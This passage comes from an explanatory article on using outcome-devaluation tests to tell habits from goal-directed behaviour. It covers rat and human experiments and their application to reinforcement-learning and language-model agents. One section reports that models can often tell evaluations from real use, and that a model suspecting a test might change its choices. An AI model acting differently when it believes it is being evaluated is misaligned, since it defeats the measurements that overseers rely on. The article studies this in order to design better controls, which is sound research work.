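A new episode length can cause a subtler problem. Suppose training runs lasted 500 steps, test runs last 50, and the agent can see how many steps remain. It starts the test with 50 steps remaining, which it saw in training only near the end of a run, when there was no time left to fetch the key and reach the chest. It may therefore skip the key regardless of the chest's value.

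Many agents also have a recurrent state, a set of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next as memory. Training usually resets this state at the start of each run. If it carries over from the devaluation phase, the agent starts the test with a state shaped by a hundred empty chests, which never happened at the start of a run in training. Resetting the state avoids this, but if the network's weights were frozen during devaluation, the reset also erases everything the agent learned about the chest in that phase. A better control is to put a second copy of the agent through an equally long phase in which the chests still contain rewards, and then let it carry its own state into the test.

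### A habit in one chamber, a goal-directed action in another

A change of context weakens some learned behaviours more than others. *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference* (Steinfeld, 2019) describes an earlier experiment by Thrailkill and Bouton. They trained rats either moderately or extensively, made half of them averse to the pellets, and tested them in both the training chamber and a neutral one. All the rats pressed the lever less in the neutral chamber. But among the moderately trained rats, the gap between averse and control animals was the same size in both chambers.

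Even the moderately trained rats with an aversion had not stopped pressing completely. Thrailkill and Bouton took this leftover pressing as habit and the gap between the groups as goal-directed. The new chamber reduced the leftover pressing but not the gap, so they concluded that context changes affect habits more than goal-directed actions. This conclusion depends on the assumption that any pressing that survives devaluation is habit.

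Steinfeld then asked whether a habit could become goal-directed again. Sixteen rats pressed a lever for three sessions in chamber A, which is usually too little practice to form a habit, and then for twelve sessions in chamber B. Steinfeld devalued the pellets in both chambers and tested the rats in both. The rats with an aversion pressed reliably less than the controls in A (p = 0.034) but not in B (p = 0.234).

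A larger experiment with 48 rats added a third chamber, C, which the rats knew but where they had never pressed a lever. The effect of devaluation was reliable in A (p = 0.019) and in C (p = 0.014), but not in B (p = 0.094). Leaving the place where the habit had formed seemed enough to make the rats sensitive to the food's value again.

These figures do not establish that the effect differs in size between the two chambers, even though it was reliable in one and not in the other. The direct test of that difference was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.25 in the smaller one), and the result for B in the larger experiment does not rule out some sensitivity there too.

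Another of Steinfeld's experiments produced a sharper but less orderly contrast. Sixteen rats had twelve sessions of practice in one chamber and were then tested without food in another. On the first day, the rats with an aversion pressed far less than the controls (p < 0.001). By the second day the difference was no longer reliable, which Steinfeld finds difficult to explain. Back in the original chamber, there was no sign of a difference (p = 0.748). After a single devaluation treatment, the same rats would therefore be classified as goal-directed or habitual depending on the chamber and day of testing.

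Some support comes from another laboratory and a different kind of test. Barfield, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Regulation of actions and habits by ventral hippocampal trkB and adolescent corticosteroid exposure*, gave adolescent mice a stress hormone that later made them prone to habits. The researchers then made one of two trained actions unlikely to bring food, which changes the action's outcome but not the food's value. In the usual surroundings, after further training, the treated mice performed both actions about equally. The researchers tested other mice, seven treated and seven untreated, in new surroundings, and both groups favoured the action that was still likely to bring food.

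Bouton explains such results by proposing that practice adds a habit without erasing the earlier knowledge, and that the habit suppresses this knowledge mainly in the context where the habit formed. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, habit learning erases the knowledge, which makes it hard to explain why the knowledge returns in a new chamber.

Artificial agents don't necessarily work this way. The basic Q-learner has only its cached values, so a new maze can't restore knowledge the agent never had. But an agent that combines a planner with cached values could look habitual in the familiar maze and goal-directed in an altered one, if the change disrupts the cached values more than the planner. Some planning agents also infer which context they are in, and may fail to apply what they learned about the chest if they infer that the test is a different context.

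### Where the outcome loses its value

Test results can depend on where devaluation happens as well as where the test happens. In *Effect of context on the instrumental reinforcer devaluation effect produced by taste-aversion*, Bouton, Allan and colleagues (2021) trained rats to press a lever for food pellets in the same kind of chamber. Some rats then became ill after eating the pellets in that chamber, and others after eating them in their home cages. Only the rats that had been ill in the lever chamber pressed less in the test. The result was the same when a second chamber replaced the home cage and the researchers matched the rats' exposure to both chambers.

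The rats in the other group had learned the aversion, since they refused free pellets when they were back in the lever chamber. Yet in the extinction test, they pressed for a food they would not have eaten. Researchers would normally call this pressing a habit, but the same training had produced goal-directed pressing in the rats that fell ill in the lever chamber. The result looks like a false negative, and a consumption test would not have revealed it.

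The same dependence on place can appear only after a delay. Parkes (2016), in *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation*, trained rats to perform two actions for two foods, then let them eat one of the foods for an hour in separate feeding cages. Immediately afterwards and two hours later, rats pressed less for the food they had eaten. After five hours, they still ate less of that food but no longer pressed less for it. Rats fed in the training chamber instead still pressed less for the food they had eaten after five hours.

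If an experimenter devalues chests in a separate room containing only a chest, the key-and-chest agent may learn only that chests in that room are worthless. It would then still have a good reason to fetch the key in the original maze. This is a reason to run the devaluation phase in the training maze. A language model could make a similar distinction if it learns about the change in the chests' value from a separate document that seems to describe another game.

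### A meal can turn a habit back into an action

The devaluation procedure can also change how the animal controls its action. In *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action*, Bouton, Broomer and colleagues (2020) trained rats extensively to press a lever for pellets, then made some of them averse to the pellets. The aversion had no effect on pressing, which suggested a habit. Other rats went through the same procedure but unexpectedly received a different kind of pellet for 30 minutes just before the test. Among these rats, those with an aversion pressed less than those without.

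Fullness can't explain the difference, because both groups being compared had eaten the extra meal. The meal appears to have made the rats take the value of the original pellets into account again. Similarly, when the lever unexpectedly delivered a new kind of pellet in the final training session, later devaluation of the original pellet reduced pressing.

This complicates satiety tests, which always involve a meal shortly beforehand. The meal may be why Bouton and colleagues had difficulty finding habits with the satiety method, even after extensive training. Bouton suggests that something similar could explain why de Wit and colleagues repeatedly failed to find habits in people. The participants may have formed habits that some feature of the procedure then switched off, but this remains speculative until someone identifies the feature.

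A rat that becomes goal-directed after a surprise meal does use its knowledge of the outcome during the test, so the result is not strictly a false positive. However, it does not show that the rat would have used that knowledge under ordinary conditions.

Meals can also hide an animal's sensitivity to devaluation. In Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017), *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that worked for sugar water appeared to develop a habit. But the control meal, food pellets, supplied more calories than the sugar water. The pellets may have left the rats too full to press much for sugar water they still wanted, which would have shrunk the difference between the two tests. The researchers trained 11 more rats and replaced the pellets with an unsweetened drink that had the same calories as the sugar water. They concluded that unequal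 fullness had not caused the apparent habit.

### Trained agents in altered games

Reinforcement-learning agents can be sensitive to changes that people hardly notice. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had been trained on. The agents' scores dropped sharply, whereas people coped well.

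In Pong, for example, the computer-controlled opponent normally follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. If the opponent stops moving after it returns a shot, the game should be easier, but the agent misses because it has lost the signal it relied on. The agent still values winning, so its misses are not evidence of the change that a devaluation test is meant to detect.

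Devaluation may alter a maze in this way. If an open chest used to glow and the worthless one doesn't, an agent that steered by the glow may lose its way and collect fewer keys. The drop would reflect a loss of competence. By contrast, an agent whose goal has changed still acts efficiently but heads somewhere else. The key-collecting agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, for example, still found their way around the new mazes.

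It helps to record the agent's whole path. An agent that bumps into walls, circles, or stops halfway to the key has probably lost competence. Lost competence is a much less plausible explanation if the agent goes directly to the torch and lights the beacon. Paths can still mislead, since an agent may be able to navigate the route to the torch but not the route to the key.

### Reworded prompts and suspected tests

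Language models are sensitive to wording and layout as well as meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied details such as spacing, separators and capital letters without changing the content of each question. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. This is an extreme case from a model far weaker than current ones, so the figure shouldn't be applied to newer agents, but it shows why experimenters need to measure how edits that preserve meaning affect the particular model they are testing.

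Suppose a language-model agent fetches the key in 90% of runs with its original prompt. The experimenter adds "Chests are now worth 0 points", and fetching drops to 30%. If irrelevant sentences of the same length, in the same position, reduce fetching to 80%, 75% and 70%, they lower it by 15 percentage points on average, and the change in value could account for about 45 of the 60 percentage points. If the irrelevant sentences instead produce rates anywhere from 25% to 88%, the drop to 30% is only weak evidence that the agent responded to the change in value.

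An edit may also make the model suspect a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models could therefore often make the distinction, but the experiment asked them directly. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not bring it up unprompted.

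A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the result of a devaluation test in either direction. In a maze with nothing else to do, a sudden announcement that chests are worthless looks rather like a puzzle. The model may leave the key alone because it infers that the experimenter wants to see it adapt, or it may keep fetching the key because it treats the announcement as a trick. Neither result shows what it would do during ordinary work.

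Experimenters can count how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test after real edits and after sham edits. If it does so in 40% of runs after the real edit and 5% after the sham, the two conditions differ in more than the value of the chest. Rewriting both edits until they raise suspicion about equally often is better than dropping the runs that mention a test, because the remaining runs may differ in other ways and suspicion may be present without appearing in the written reasoning.

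### Choosing controls

The choice test described earlier helps with these problems only if the changed conditions weaken both actions equally. If a new wall hides the key but not the torch, the agent may favour the torch for reasons unrelated to chests.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired group (same food and illness, on separate days) | Effects of the injections, the food or the handling alone | A general loss of interest in the place where the food turned bad |
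| Equal amounts eaten before each test | Differences in fullness, if the calories also match | The meal may make both groups more goal-directed |
| Sham edits of the same length and position | Effects of adding any text at all | The real edit may still be more surprising or discouraging |
| Test in the training context | A decrement caused by new surroundings | A habit may hide knowledge that would appear elsewhere |
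| An unrelated skill measured alongside | A broad loss of competence | A loss confined to the route to the key |

A good unpaired group takes a lot of work, as Steinfeld's procedure shows. All the rats received injections on the same schedule and spent matched amounts of time in the chambers. The paired rats got pellets on injection days, while the unpaired rats got them on the days between. As the paired rats began to refuse pellets, Steinfeld gave both groups fewer, so that the unpaired rats would not eat far more.

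The groups still differed because only the paired rats had gone from finding good food in the chamber to finding food that made them ill. This might have made them less active there in general, which is another reason to use two levers rather than one.

For an artificial agent, the nearest equivalent of an unpaired group is a copy that visits the chest as often as the devalued copy and has as many zero-point runs, but never receives zero points in a run where it visits the chest. It might open the chest for 1 point in half of its runs and stand in an empty corridor for 0 points in the rest. The devalued copy would receive 0 points for opening the chest and 1 point for standing in the corridor. Both copies would then visit the same places and receive the same mix of rewards, but only the devalued copy would learn that the chest is worthless.

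A sham sentence for a language model should match the real one in tone and length. "Chests are made of oak" is harmless, but it contains no bad news. "Lamps are now worth 0 points" is a closer match, provided that lamps play no part in the task. Using several sham sentences guards against an odd effect from any one of them.

The unrelated skill should be about as hard as fetching the key. An agent might still be able to walk down a straight corridor after a change that leaves it unable to follow a route with six turns, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had kept its competence. A better check is to have the agent reach a marked square by a route as long as the one to the key, for a reward unrelated to chests.

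Testing in both the training maze and an altered one guards against the opposite errors found in the rat experiments. If devaluation lowers fetching by 10 points in the training maze and by 40 in the altered one, compared with sham controls in each, the agent may have knowledge that habit masks in familiar surroundings. The 30-point difference needs its own statistical test across separately trained agents. The same comparison in Steinfeld's rats fell short of significance.

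## Checking that the agent learned the new value, and nothing else

Even when the test conditions match those of training, the devaluation phase can go wrong in two opposite ways. The agent may never learn the outcome's new value, so it has no reason to stop and its persistence is not evidence of habit. Or the phase may change more than the outcome's value, so that the agent stops taking the action without using any knowledge of its outcome.

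### Rats that kept working for a drink they didn't need

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found that rats often keep working for a drink after they have had plenty of water. The researchers first gave 32 rats three half-hour sessions with a flavoured drink. Half the rats had these sessions while thirsty and half after free access to water. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the same drink. Before the extinction test, the researchers let half of each group drink as much water as they wanted.

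| State when first tasting the drink | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Only the last group differed reliably from the rest. Rats that had only ever tasted the drink while thirsty pressed for it as if they were still thirsty. An experimenter who compared only these rats with a thirsty control group would probably have called the pressing a habit.

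A second experiment shows why that would have been a mistake. Each of 24 rats tasted one drink while thirsty and another while not thirsty, then learned to earn one by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. When the researchers tested the rats without thirst, they performed the action for the drink they had first tasted without thirst less often than the other action (p < 0.05). The rats had practised both actions about equally and were no thirstier for one drink than the other. They evidently knew which action earned which drink, but had learned the lower value of only one drink.

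Psychologists call this incentive learning: an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a particular state by experiencing the outcome in that state. It also works in the other direction. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) reports that rats trained while well fed don't immediately press more when they become hungry. The effect also extends beyond food and drink. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hendersen and Graham in which rats learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room. The rats kept avoiding it in a cold room, where the warmth should have been welcome, unless they had already experienced the lamp in the cold.

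The amount of experience with the new value also matters. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995) found that the effect of re-tasting food pellets while well fed depended on how long the rats had trained. After long training, re-tasting made no reliable difference until a final experiment gave the rats more of it. A devaluation phase long enough for a lightly trained agent may therefore be too short for a heavily trained one.

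### Early and late steps towards an outcome

Incentive learning seems to matter most for actions further from the outcome. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar water, half the rats immediately received an injection that made them ill. The others received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar water.

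In the extinction test the next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action much less than the others (F(1,14) = 11.9), but performed the first action just as often (F < 1). In another experiment, all the rats became ill after the session, and half then tasted the sugar water again with the lever and chain out of reach. Those rats performed the first action less than rats that had tasted plain water instead (F(1,14) = 7.0).

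In a 2010 book chapter, Dickinson described a similar experience of his own. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt nausea only when he got close to the stalls.

In contrast to other experiments, Rescorla found that a single pairing of food with illness was enough to reduce the action that had earned the food, without re-tasting. Balleine and colleagues suggest that this was because Rescorla's rats could reach the food tray directly, whereas the rats in their earlier studies had to push open a panel after pressing the lever, which made lever pressing the action further from the food. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

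In the key-and-chest maze, the agent fetches the key first and opens the chest later. An agent that refuses to open the chest has clearly learned something about it, but that knowledge may not yet affect its decision to fetch the key.

### Salt is different

A shortage of salt can change behaviour without any new tasting. In the experiment described earlier, rats approached a lever that signalled salty water as soon as they were short of salt (Robinson and Berridge, 2013, *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*). Krieckhaus and Wolf had already found something similar with an action rather than a signal. They trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water or for various salt solutions. Rats that had earned sodium worked for it when they later became short of sodium, without first tasting it in that state (Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, *Ingestive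 Classics*).

One possible reason is that rats have an inborn appetite for salt, so expecting salt is enough to attract a rat that needs it. Whatever the reason, an experimenter can't assume that a change of state has or hasn't changed an outcome's value.

Artificial agents have no inborn appetites unless a designer builds them in. Suppose a robot earns points for reaching a charger only when its battery is low, and every training run starts with a low battery. At test, the battery is full and the robot still heads for the charger. It can read its battery level, but it never learned in training that charging is worthless when the battery is full. Before the test, the experimenter should start the robot right beside the charger with a full battery and let it reach the charger without earning points. An agent that takes its current goal as an input and has trained on many goals is a different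 case.

### Mild and strong devaluation in people

Even when people have experienced the devalued outcome, the change in its value may be too small to affect what they do. In a 2010 experiment, Schwabe and Wolf taught people to choose symbols that brought chocolate milk or orange juice, then had them eat chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Unstressed participants then chose the symbol for the drink that matched the food they had eaten less often. Participants who had just been through a stressful procedure kept choosing both symbols, which the researchers took as a sign of habit.

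Buabang, Boddez and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes in Food Consumption Under Stress*, repeated the experiment with a harsher treatment. They mixed one of the drinks with Tween 20, a colourless substance that tastes very bad. For the stressful procedure, participants held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while being filmed. The 68 people in the final sample chose the symbol for the spoiled drink on 62% of its trials and the symbol for the other drink on 72% (p = 0.006). The effect did not differ reliably between stressed and unstressed people (p = 0.333).

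The obvious explanation is that fullness was too weak a treatment, but Buabang and colleagues did not directly compare it with spoiling the drink. They also gave three more doses of the spoiled drink between the stressful procedure and the test, because in an earlier study of theirs the effect on people's desire for the drink had worn off by the time of the test. Alternatively, stressed people may have wanted chocolate milk for comfort, which it can still provide when they are full of chocolate. Fullness would then have removed only one kind of value from the drink.

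An artificial agent can also have a reason to seek an object after the object's reward is removed. In the mazes that Brown and Young (2026) built for *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, the agent lost 0.1 points per step and earned 1 point for reaching the goal object, which ended the run. If an experimenter cut the object's reward to 0, the agent would still benefit from reaching it, because it would lose 20 points by wandering until the 200-step limit. To make the object worthless to the agent, the experimenter would also have to remove the step penalty or stop the object from ending the run.

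A weak devaluation can also change one measure without changing another. Eder and Dignath (2015), in *Cue-elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation*, had people press keys for two lemonades and then spoiled one of them with Tween 20. When participants had to drink their winnings after each block of the test, they pressed far less for the spoiled lemonade, and pictures associated with it no longer increased their pressing. Other participants, who expected to take their winnings home in bottles, also pressed much less for the spoiled lemonade, but its pictures still increased their pressing, from 3.2 presses per picture to 6.9. The lemonade's value clearly affected this second group, but an experimenter who measured only the effect of the pictures could easily have missed it.

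### Offering the outcome directly

The usual safeguard is a consumption test. At the end of their experiments, Eder and Dignath let participants choose which lemonade to drink. When participants had to drink the lemonade they won, everyone chose the unspoiled one. When they could take it home, 4 of 30 chose the spoiled one and were excluded from the analysis. If those four had kept pressing for the spoiled lemonade, it would have been better evidence that they still liked it than that they were acting out of habit.

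As a second check, the experimenter can let the action produce its outcome again after the extinction test. When Lopez and colleagues did this, the two groups of rats without thirst pressed at 71% and 77% of their training rate, compared with 96% and 85% for the thirsty groups (p < 0.05). These included the rats without thirst that had pressed at 107% in extinction, so the drink was less attractive to them once it arrived. In the first experiment by Balleine and colleagues, rats with an aversion to the sugar water began this session like the controls and then quickly reduced both actions.

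This test has to come last, and it can't replace the extinction test, because it teaches the agent what its action now brings.

With an artificial agent, the experimenter can run these checks on a copy, so they can't affect the main test. The simplest check is the consumption test described earlier, with the chest and the beacon both within reach. For the test with real outcomes, the experimenter switches learning back on and lets the copy fetch the key and open the worthless chest. The experimenter also runs a second copy, for which chests still give 1 point, to see how much fetching would have changed without the devaluation.

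If the agent has a network that predicts rewards, the experimenter can also test more directly whether it learned the new value, by showing it an opened chest and checking that the predicted reward is close to 0. The prediction must come from the part of the agent that guides its choices. Many agents use one network to choose actions and another to estimate expected future reward, and the second may have learned that the chest is worthless while the first has hardly changed.

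The experimenter can ask a language model what a chest is worth. It is best to ask in a separate copy of the conversation, because the question might otherwise remind the model of the change. But a correct answer does not show whether the model will act on the new value.

### Agents that recognised useless results and kept searching

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measured this gap between judgement and action. They gave seven language-model agents questions that required combining two facts, along with a tool for searching ten paragraphs. Each agent had eight actions to search or answer. In some runs the tool failed, and every search returned a paragraph that belonged to a different question.

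After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent for a one-word verdict, useful or useless. The agent never saw the question. Every model whose verdicts they recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. All but one also called a paragraph with a needed fact useful 77–98% of the time when they first found it, so those models weren't simply calling everything useless.

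The agents seldom stopped to answer, even after five useless verdicts in a row. At that point, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 1 of 292, and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. Stopping would often have led to a correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only 1 of 284 questions at that point, but when the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

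The researchers also tested why the agents stopped when they did. An agent may be more likely to answer after five useless results than after two because time is running out, so they compared decisions made at the same step by whether the agent had seen any useful results. If agents stop because their tool has failed, they should answer more often when every result has been useless. The four open models answered less often in that case, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Part of that gap could arise because a useful result gives an agent something to answer with. In a further analysis that allowed for this, each extra useless result still made the three smallest models slightly less likely to answer.

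Giving the agents more information helped little. When the researchers stated the limit of eight actions, the small models mostly waited for the last one, and when the researchers doubled the limit, the models waited for the sixteenth. Showing the small models a running count of their useless verdicts didn't make them use it to decide when to stop. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly in response to the evidence, and even it often used all its allowed actions. Every model succeeded more often with the failing tool when the surrounding software allowed it only to answer after five useless verdicts.

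So a model can judge a result correctly and still not act on that judgement. In a devaluation test, a model's statement that chests are worth 0 points is good evidence that it has learned the new value, but poor evidence that the value will influence its choice.

The searching wasn't necessarily a habit, though. The agents' goal was still to answer the question, and a useless result showed only that the last search had failed. Another query might have worked, and in some runs the tool did recover after one to three failures. The basic instructions didn't mention the limit on actions or penalize searches, so an agent had little reason to limit its searches. Qwen3-8B also overestimated its chances of success if it continued, which would make further searching goal-directed but mistaken. That explanation doesn't fit Llama-3.1-8B, which answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates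 favoured answering.

The agents' behaviour also depended on whether they had an alternative. When Zhang and colleagues added a slower backup tool that worked, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result. Behaviour that changes so readily doesn't look much like a fixed response to the situation. A stronger test for habit would make the answer itself worthless, confirm that the agent expects nothing of value from another search, and give it something better to do.

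### When a lower value spreads to the action

The devaluation phase can also change values it was not meant to change. The basic Q-learner described earlier stores a separate number for each action in each situation, so learning about the chest does not change the value of fetching the key. Most modern agents instead calculate values from features that many situations share, so learning about one situation changes the values of others.

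A small example uses two features, being gold and being a chest. The agent multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

V = w₁ · gold + w₂ · chest

The chest and the key are both gold, so opening the chest has both features and fetching the key has only the first. If training has left w₁ at 0.9 and w₂ at 0.1, opening the chest is worth 1 and fetching the key is worth 0.9.

In the devaluation phase, the agent opens the chest and gets r = 0 points. A gradient step, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, changes the weights as follows:

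wᵢ ← wᵢ + η (r − V) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent, and η is the learning rate, set to 0.25. The error is 0 − 1 = −1, so both weights fall by 0.25. Opening the chest is now worth 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. But the value of fetching the key has also fallen, from 0.9 to 0.65, because it depends on the weight for gold.

| Empty chests opened | w₁ (gold) | w₂ (chest) | Value of opening the chest | Value of fetching the key |
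|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.53 | −0.28 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Many | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

In general, one step changes the value of fetching the key by η times the error times the number of features the key and chest share, so the value stays the same if they share none.

Suppose the agent can also fetch a silver torch, which has its own weight and is worth 0.8 to fetch. Before devaluation, the agent prefers the key, at 0.9. After encountering a single empty chest, it prefers the torch. It therefore passes the choice test, although nothing in the calculation represents that the key opens the chest. A gold spoon that opened nothing would have lost value in the same way.

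One remedy is to cross the colours, so that the key matches the beacon and the torch matches the chest. Devaluing the chest would then lower the torch's value through their shared colour and push the agent towards the key, whereas a goal-directed agent should favour the torch. But a neural network learns its own features, which the experimenter can't simply list. The key and the chest might share a feature merely because both regularly came shortly before a reward.

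### Evidence that agents value features

Brown and Young's experiment shows that trained agents attach value to shared features. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents had one training stage. The other 96 had a second stage with its own goal object, which was sometimes the same as the first. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

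The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and in about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would usually choose. Agents tended to favour objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape generally influenced their choices more than colour did. Training on one feature could also raise or lower the value of another.

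This supports the idea behind the two-feature example but doesn't directly demonstrate the problem. No object lost its reward after training, and the agents didn't have to fetch one object to reach another. In the experiment, value spread between objects, but a false positive in a devaluation test requires it to spread from an outcome to the action that earns it.

The two-stage agents also show that devaluation can be incomplete. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. If an experimenter tries to devalue chests by training the agent only on beacons, the agent may therefore still value chests. To devalue them, the experimenter needs to have the agent open chests and get no reward.

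### Checks for unwanted changes

If the agent predicts rewards with a separate network, the most direct protection is to retrain only that network during the devaluation phase and freeze the parts that recognise objects, predict what happens next and choose actions. Freezing them also keeps a world model from forgetting how keys and chests work. If the agent then fetches the key less often, the change must have come through its predictions of reward. Changes in those predictions can still generalise too far, so the experimenter should check that the network hasn't started to predict a penalty for picking up the key itself.

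Many agents have no separate reward network, and freezing the whole agent would prevent it from learning the new value. The experimenter can instead compare the agent's action values before and after devaluation. With the agent at the start of the maze and learning off, the experimenter records the values of fetching the key, the torch and an unrelated gold object. In the example, the key drops from 0.9 to 0.4 while the torch stays at 0.8. The agent hasn't fetched a key in the meantime and doesn't plan, so the drop can't reflect knowledge of where keys lead. If an agent gives only the probabilities of its actions, the experimenter can compare those. If it combines stored values with planning, the experimenter should read the stored values with the planner off.

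Another check is to devalue a look-alike, an object that resembles the outcome but that no action led to in training. Suppose the maze designer adds a gold vase. The agent has never seen a vase, but values it at 0.9 because it is gold. If the agent learns that vases are worth 0, the key's value falls to 0.45, almost as far as it fell when the chest became worthless.

That result is ambiguous on its own because the chest's value has also fallen, from 1 to 0.55, which would give a planning agent less reason to fetch the key too. The experimenter can fix this by mixing in runs where the agent starts beside the chest and still earns 1 point for opening it. The weights then settle so that the vase is worth 0, the chest 1 and the key 0.6. A planning agent would still value the key at 0.9, since it leads to the chest nine times in ten. This agent prefers the torch, at 0.8, only because the key is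 the same colour as the worthless vase.

Devaluing the look-alike vase is a strict form of sham devaluation, since it involves similar retraining and a similar loss of reward but leaves the chest's value intact. If the rate of fetching the key drops by 50 percentage points after the real devaluation and by 45 after the sham, knowledge of the outcome can explain little of the drop. A small drop after the sham is better evidence that the agent used such knowledge, but the network may still be responding to a resemblance between the key and the chest that the vase doesn't share. Using several look-alikes, some similar in colour and others in shape or position, makes the experimenter less likely to miss such a resemblance.

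## Exploration and randomness in choice

An agent may have learned the chest's new value perfectly and still fetch the key. A separate rule turns its values into actions, and many such rules include some randomness so that the agent keeps trying actions it might otherwise ignore. A devaluation test therefore measures the effect of this rule as well as the agent's knowledge.

### The same knowledge with different amounts of noise

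The simplest such rule is epsilon-greedy choice. With probability ε (epsilon), the agent picks one of its actions at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest value. Suppose a perfect planner has four actions and ε is 0.1. One choice in ten is random, and a quarter of those fall on the devalued action, so the planner still takes it 2.5% of the time.

Even a 2.5% chance of taking the devalued action on each choice can affect the results, depending on what the experimenter counts. If the agent makes 50 choices in a run, the chance that it takes the devalued action at least once is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or 72%. An experimenter who scored each run by whether the action ever occurred would think the planner was mostly insensitive to devaluation.

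The softmax rule from the earlier example with three options makes the problem worse, because its randomness depends on the values. With two actions, A and B, it becomes:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v(A) − v(B))))

Here β is the inverse temperature, which was 2 in the earlier example. Both actions start with a value of 1, and devaluation reduces A's value to 0.

| Inverse temperature | P(A) before | P(A) after |
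|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 48% |

All four agents have the same knowledge, yet the first looks perfectly goal-directed and the last looks habitual. The noisier agents also need far more testing. An 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance threshold requires roughly 20 independent runs per condition when β is 2, and roughly 250 when β is 0.5.

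Noise can also create an apparent devaluation effect. An agent that relies on cached values of 1 for A and 0.5 for B chooses A 88% of the time when β is 4. If β is only 1 during the test, perhaps because the experimenter increased exploration for the devaluation phase and forgot to reset it, the agent chooses A 62% of the time. Its preference for A falls by 26 percentage points even though it has learned nothing about A's outcome. Counterbalancing cancels this drop, just as it cancels shifts caused by a general loss of motivation.

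### Exploring on purpose

Random exploration spreads an agent's choices across all its available actions. Directed exploration steers the agent towards things it knows little about, usually through a bonus, an extra reward that the agent generates internally. Shahid distinguishes bonuses for novelty (reaching rarely visited states), curiosity (encountering outcomes that the agent's model predicted badly) and competence (gaining control over its environment).

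An exploration bonus can make a caching agent look sensitive to devaluation, or make a planner look habitual. Suppose a caching agent values fetching the key at 0.9, and the test maze has a new side passage that carries a novelty bonus of 1. The agent goes down the passage and fetches fewer keys. Now suppose a planner correctly values the chest at 0 but has opened few chests since the change. A bonus of 1 for checking the chest again makes the key worth 0.9 to the planner, so it fetches the key rather than a torch worth 0.8. Switching learning off can prolong this, because the agent may never record that it has already checked the chest.

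Devaluation also makes a given bonus matter more. A bonus of 0.3 outweighs a chest worth 0 but not one worth 1. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) offers some evidence that a bonus's effect depends on what else is rewarded. In its tasks, a novelty bonus interfered with frequent rewards for the behaviour that the task required, but still helped when equally frequent rewards were given for something uninformative. An experimenter therefore can't measure the bonus's influence before devaluation and subtract it afterwards.

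People stray in a similar way. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), participants searched 61 linked images for three that paid 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. Fifty of the images formed a region where most moves led somewhere random and no image paid. The researchers arranged the links so that everyone would find the same paying image, whose value differed between participants.

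Participants who had found only 2 francs kept returning to the random region and showed no sign of losing interest over four further rounds. Even some who had already found the top prize went back. Not knowing the path is a poor explanation, because 30 of the 57 participants in the analysis later reconstructed all of it, from the dead ends to the last image before the prize. A model of novelty-seeking best fitted the participants' choices.

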